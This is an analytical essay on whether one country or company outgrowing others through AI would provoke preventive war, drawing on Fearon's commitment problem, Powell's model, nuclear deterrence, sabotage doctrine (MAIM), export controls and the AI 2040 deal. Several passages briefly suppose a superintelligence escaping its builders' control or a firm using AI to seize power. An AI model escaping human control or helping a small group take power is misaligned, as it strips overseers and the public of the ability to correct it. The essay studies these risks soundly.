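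Nobody seems to have done this count for AI companies, but political influence doesn't seem to have grown in proportion to economic weight in 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, and it still couldn't get the Pentagon to accept two restrictions on how the military uses its model.

However, revenue might not turn into political influence at a steady rate. As long as the Pentagon can turn to OpenAI, extra revenue gives Anthropic little influence over it. If one company's models became far better than all the others, that company's influence could grow suddenly, with hardly any change in revenue beforehand. A better indicator of influence than revenue is how long a government would need to replace its main AI supplier, and how much worse the replacement would be.

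## Would rivals let it happen peacefully?

A government that fears a domestic company can tax it, split it up or take it over. It has no such powers over a foreign country, so stopping that country's growth may require sanctions, sabotage or war. A growing country that threatens nobody can still give its rivals a reason to attack, because they can see that they will be weaker later.

### Fearing the peace

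War destroys things that both sides want, so two countries should always be able to find a deal that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A rising country can promise to be generous once it is strong, but no court can hold it to the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

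In Fearon's account, a rival can have reason to start a war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had kept Kuwait and conquered Saudi Arabia, it wouldn't have invaded the United States, but it would have had great power over the price of oil. An AI leader that outgrows its rivals could similarly dictate terms to them.

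*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a simple condition for when an expected shift in power leads to war. Suppose two countries divide something valuable every year, and each country's bargaining power is its chance of winning all of it in a war. One country, the rival, has half of the bargaining power today but expects to have only a tenth from next year on. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of what they divide.

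If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original stakes, every year. If it waits, the leader can offer it everything this year. From next year, the leader could get 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, by fighting, so it will leave the rival at most 28%. Over six years the two choices are equally good for the rival, and over any longer period fighting now is better.

Both countries would prefer a permanent even split to war, since each would get 50% instead of 40%. The leader might even sincerely offer one, but the rival knows that next year the leader could get 72% by fighting. A peaceful deal would then leave the rival at most 28%, and only if the leader accepted no more than it could win by fighting. In Fearon's version, the stronger side makes the demands, so the rival would get only the 8% it could then win by fighting.

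If both countries care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the rival fights when

shift in power × (1 − d) > d,

where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. A single drop of less than 25 points wouldn't meet the condition. Nor would the 40-point drop if war destroyed more than about 29% of the stakes.

The speed of the decline matters too, because a slower one gives the leader more years in which to buy the rival off.

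| Time for the rival's power to fall from 50% to 10% | Most it can get by waiting | What it can expect by fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35% | 40% |
| 2 years | 42% | 40% |
| 4 years | 53% | 40% |

*Yearly averages for a rival that values each year 10% less than the one before. The leader concedes everything until the fall is complete.*

So the same loss of power leads to war if it takes one year, but peace is possible if it takes two. Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because a real leader is unlikely to concede everything for two years.

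Fearon thinks fear of decline usually combines with other causes of war, such as misjudging the other side's resolve. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, which made them readier to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon is more cautious than the historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom he quotes as claiming that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

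### How fast could AI shift power?

If bargaining power simply followed output, most peaceful growth would be too slow to meet Powell's condition. If one of two countries with equal output grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the other, it needs 22 years to go from half of their combined output to nine tenths. To do it in one year, its output would have to grow ninefold relative to the other country's. Only the most extreme forecasts of an AI boom come close to that.

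But power could shift long before output does. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which builds it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage. On that view, a rival would have to act before the technology exists. The post adds that AI worsens another of Fearon's causes of war. Satellites can show a data centre's size but not which algorithms it runs, so rivals may badly misjudge each other's strength.

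Leaders also act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. RAND research by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judges preventive war unlikely overall. But the risk depends on political leaders believing in powerful AI, so Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, concludes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that explaining the technology to them could make war more likely. Clark still notes that most people would find it crazy not to tell them.

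I find that judgement reasonable for now, because an attack would certainly do harm, while the loss of power it is meant to prevent is still a disputed forecast.

### Russia, North Korea and the limits of being rich

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised a different objection to Davidson's essay on outgrowing the world. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country, because both could use nuclear weapons if it threatened something they cared about enough. Before 1945, a country's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy. Winter-Levy argues that nuclear weapons broke this link, so even enormous growth wouldn't amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

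Fearon makes the same argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor country can outbid a rich one if it cares more about the outcome.

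Davidson agreed that the essay should have dealt with this. He replied that a country with such a huge economic advantage would also have a huge technological one, which at some point would probably let it remove its rival's ability to strike back. He called this more speculative. One reader suggested that a leader with most of its industry in space could survive a nuclear attack.

Removing the deterrent would be very hard. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to do it:

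- destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once
- disable the networks that carry its orders to fire
- build missile defences good enough to stop whatever it launches.

To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would have to find every one of its missile submarines in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. If the leader had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others, it would have only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten, and one survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand. The rival could also add decoys, play recordings of submarines underwater or cut its command systems off from outside networks. Fearon adds that missile defence is useless against a bomb smuggled into a city.

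These arguments are strong if the leader is a year or two ahead, but weaker if it is the equivalent of fifty years ahead, because nobody in 1975 could have listed the ways to find a submarine in 2025. Winter-Levy accepts that very fast progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals adapt, but he expects the build-up of sensors and missile defences to be visible, which would give rivals time to respond. But a sudden improvement in how a country analyses data it already collects might not be visible.

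Deterrents also protect only so much. North Korea is safe from invasion, but it is poor and has little influence over the world economy. A country can't credibly threaten nuclear war over a neighbour growing by 13% a year or filling up space with solar collectors. So a leader could still come to own nearly everything outside its nuclear-armed rivals' borders, though this falls short of Bostrom's complete domination.

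Nuclear weapons make peaceful growth safer in one way, since a war that destroys more than half of the stakes can never meet Powell's condition. But if Davidson's reply is right, growth becomes more dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose its deterrent in five years has a reason to act before then.

### Sabotage as a cheaper option

A rival could respond without starting a full-scale war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that it would turn to sabotage. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises MAIM as rivals answering any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data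 centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are easy enough that AI powers already live under this threat, and that it could deter them all from seeking dominance.

Sabotage by a rival can be very effective during fast growth, even if it only delays the leading project. If output doubles every month, a three-month delay halves a six-month lead and cuts the leader's size advantage from 64-fold to eightfold.

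Deciding when to attack is harder. A country that outgrows others through research and trade may never cross a line as obvious as a bomb test. Its research data centres may look just like the ones that serve customers. An attack could also fail, since a project can keep copies of its model in several places. And Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that the victim may not be able to tell who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination. That makes retaliation a weak deterrent, and the victim could punish the wrong country.

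Critics of MAIM also dislike its dependence on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. Greater resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying easy to damage. If every country protects its own data centres, sabotage is no longer easy, and a worried rival must either accept its decline or do something much more violent.

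### Does racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions usually used to justify an American race to superintelligence are strong reasons not to race. They accept that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and that other governments know this. But if China knows that losing would leave it defenceless, it has a strong reason to steal the technology or attack the project. Successful theft would erase the American lead, and China would be more likely to attack if it couldn't steal the technology.

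Even a country that wins the race might lose control of an AI stronger than any army, or the few people who control that AI might take over the state. So Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their invented example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

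With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the payoffs. If a government thinks that winning alone is worth 12 instead of 2, it will race whatever its rival does. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and it rates the two outcomes as equally bad. It therefore races, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

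Verification is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They admit this could change if training became possible on smaller or scattered sites. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about AI in general, placing it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors would see too many secrets.

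In a critique written for Convergence Analysis, where Katzke works, Mateusz disputes the first assumption instead, arguing that a decisive advantage may not be achievable in time. The two countries could then end up in an armed stand-off like the Cold War, both worse off than before the race.

Katzke and Futerman mostly have a sudden military leap in mind, so their argument may apply only partly to peaceful growth. In a footnote, they say they think a leader that pulls away gradually is less likely to reach a decisive advantage, because its technology would spread and because its rivals would see the result coming and could intervene long before then. But if the technology spreads, rivals also have less to fear. The second reason assumes that rivals would agree on when to act, and a country whose share of world output falls by two percentage points a year can always put off the decision for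 another year.

### Would the leader itself stay peaceful?

A leader can also have a reason to attack if it expects its followers to catch up, because it is about to lose power. Suppose it has 90% of the bargaining power now and expects to have 50% next year. If fighting is expected to destroy a fifth of the stakes, the leader can expect 72% by fighting now and at most 60% by waiting. The 40-point shift meets Powell's condition, just as it did for the follower.

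Kokotajlo told Davidson that the first group to build superintelligence would realise it could avoid sharing power with a rival six months behind by slowing that rival down. It might use new weapons or political manoeuvres that its AI had devised in the meantime. Burdette and Demelash similarly find that countries are more likely to use preventive war to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one.

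Kokotajlo expects the same of a company, even one only three months ahead. He says companies already break the law when they think they can get away with it, and a lot can happen in politics in three months. He can imagine a leading company proposing that all American AI projects pool their chips to beat China, with fine print that would put the company's managers in charge or have its AI run on most of the chips. Davidson finds this plausible but suspects it depends on how good AI becomes at persuasion and strategy.

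The best evidence against Kokotajlo is that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atom bomb and knew the Soviets would eventually build one. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't want another war or the blame for starting one, and thought the public wouldn't tolerate a first strike. The comparison isn't perfect, because an attack in those years would have killed huge numbers of people. A leader with much better AI might be able to ruin a rival's training run without killing anyone or leaving a trace. I expect this would tempt many governments that would never consider a nuclear strike.

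### Are export controls peaceful?

A leader can also openly hinder its rivals by withholding technology, which Davidson thinks it would have to do to outgrow the world. This fits the definition of peaceful growth, but it can make war more likely because it speeds up the follower's decline and reduces what the follower would lose by fighting.

If the leader cuts off trade with a follower, it can make war more likely, because war then has less left to destroy. Suppose the follower expects to lose 20 points of bargaining power. If war would destroy 20% of the stakes, the follower has no reason to start one, since keeping those points would be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the original stakes, less than the war would destroy. If the leader has already cut off trade, war might destroy only 15%. Keeping the points would then be worth 0.2 × 0.85 = 17%, more than the war would destroy, so the follower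 fights.

Japan in 1941 is the usual warning that a country may attack rather than fall behind its rivals. It bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The Japanese navy had enough fuel for perhaps two years and would get weaker every month. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. The embargo wasn't the only cause, since Japan was already at war in China and wanted an empire, but it gave Japan a reason to attack soon rather than wait.

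American controls on AI chips haven't put China in that position. Chips aren't used up the way oil is, and China can make some of its own. Since Washington introduced broad controls in October 2022, Beijing has responded mainly with economic measures. It required export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths, which carmakers need for magnets, and Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week. That October it announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which Washington also suspended some of its own.

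In 2026 China was still looking for substitutes, through distillation and its own chipmaking machines, and its officials were still willing to talk. So rivals have tolerated export controls for four years without violence. This is encouraging, but in those years America's lead in AI was only months and had little effect on either country's share of world output.

A blockade of Taiwan would be a much more serious response, because factories there make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns of an AI race taking place while Taiwan is a flash point. As long as China can still buy some of those chips, a blockade would hurt it too, but each tightening of the export controls slightly weakens that reason to hold back.

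### What could make growth acceptable?

The simplest proposal is to share the gains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a coalition of democracies offer other countries the benefits of powerful AI in return for supporting its strategy. If world output grows tenfold, even a small share of the gains could make everyone richer than they are now.

But a rival that accepts yearly payments has to trust the leader not to stop them. Fearon's analysis suggests that the leader could give the rival sources of strength instead of income. In the 19th century, a great power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack. In the worked example, the rival won't fight if it can count on 40% a year, which requires its bargaining power to stay at 25% or more. In an AI economy, keeping that much power might require having chips,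 robot factories and copies of the best models on its own soil.

Giving chips to a rival can protect the leader from attack because it stops the leader from pulling too far ahead, but a leader that gives away enough to be safe may no longer be able to outgrow the world. The leader might also fear that the rival would use the chips to demand more. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 because the Finns thought he would use them that way.

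Another approach is to make the leader's promises believable. The LessWrong post on AI and war suggests AI lie detectors for the national leaders who sign a treaty, or a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Both are a long way from working. A government that controls the AI could retrain it after signing, and its rivals would have to inspect the model to know that it hadn't. An inspection could also backfire by showing that the leader was further ahead than anyone had thought.

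The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. It describes a deal between the United States and China, later joined by other countries, that delays superintelligence until 2040. Its main plan, Plan A, rests on four principles, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report:

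- **Slower progress.** Governments ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research.
- **Open research.** Companies publish how they train their models and what their research data centres do.
- **Comparable capability.** Several companies in several countries reach about the same level.
- **Reversibility.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing.

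The third principle addresses the commitment problem by keeping any country from falling so far behind that it fears staying at peace. Economies could still double as often as once a year, and countries would cap growth at that rate by trading permits for computing power. The cap keeps the leader's share from rising as long as the followers also grow that fast, so the plan depends heavily on the spread of technology.

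To make the deal reversible, each country could hold switches that shut down the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new ones in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. This is an ingenious way to address the fear that a broken deal would leave both sides racing with far more chips. But each government would have to give its rival the power to shut down or destroy much of its future economy. In a crisis, each might also want to disable the other's data centres before losing its own.

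Kokotajlo says inspection is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first inspection equipment would cost a few billion dollars. A secret project on smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones, though this is less certain if someone finds a way to build superintelligence with much less computing power.

The politics look harder than the engineering. The team that wrote the plan gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Axios' *First look* lists a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only just come round to AI safety, and tensions with China among the obstacles. The leader would also have to give up the most, since it must publish its methods and let others catch up. The deal would make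 sense for a government that fears losing control of its own AI or starting a war, but not for one that expects to win safely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to reach a similar result, that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would shrink the American lead only slightly, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. If China can advance mostly by itself, the United States would lose part of its lead before it had a deal. As the declining country, it would then have a reason to act quickly.
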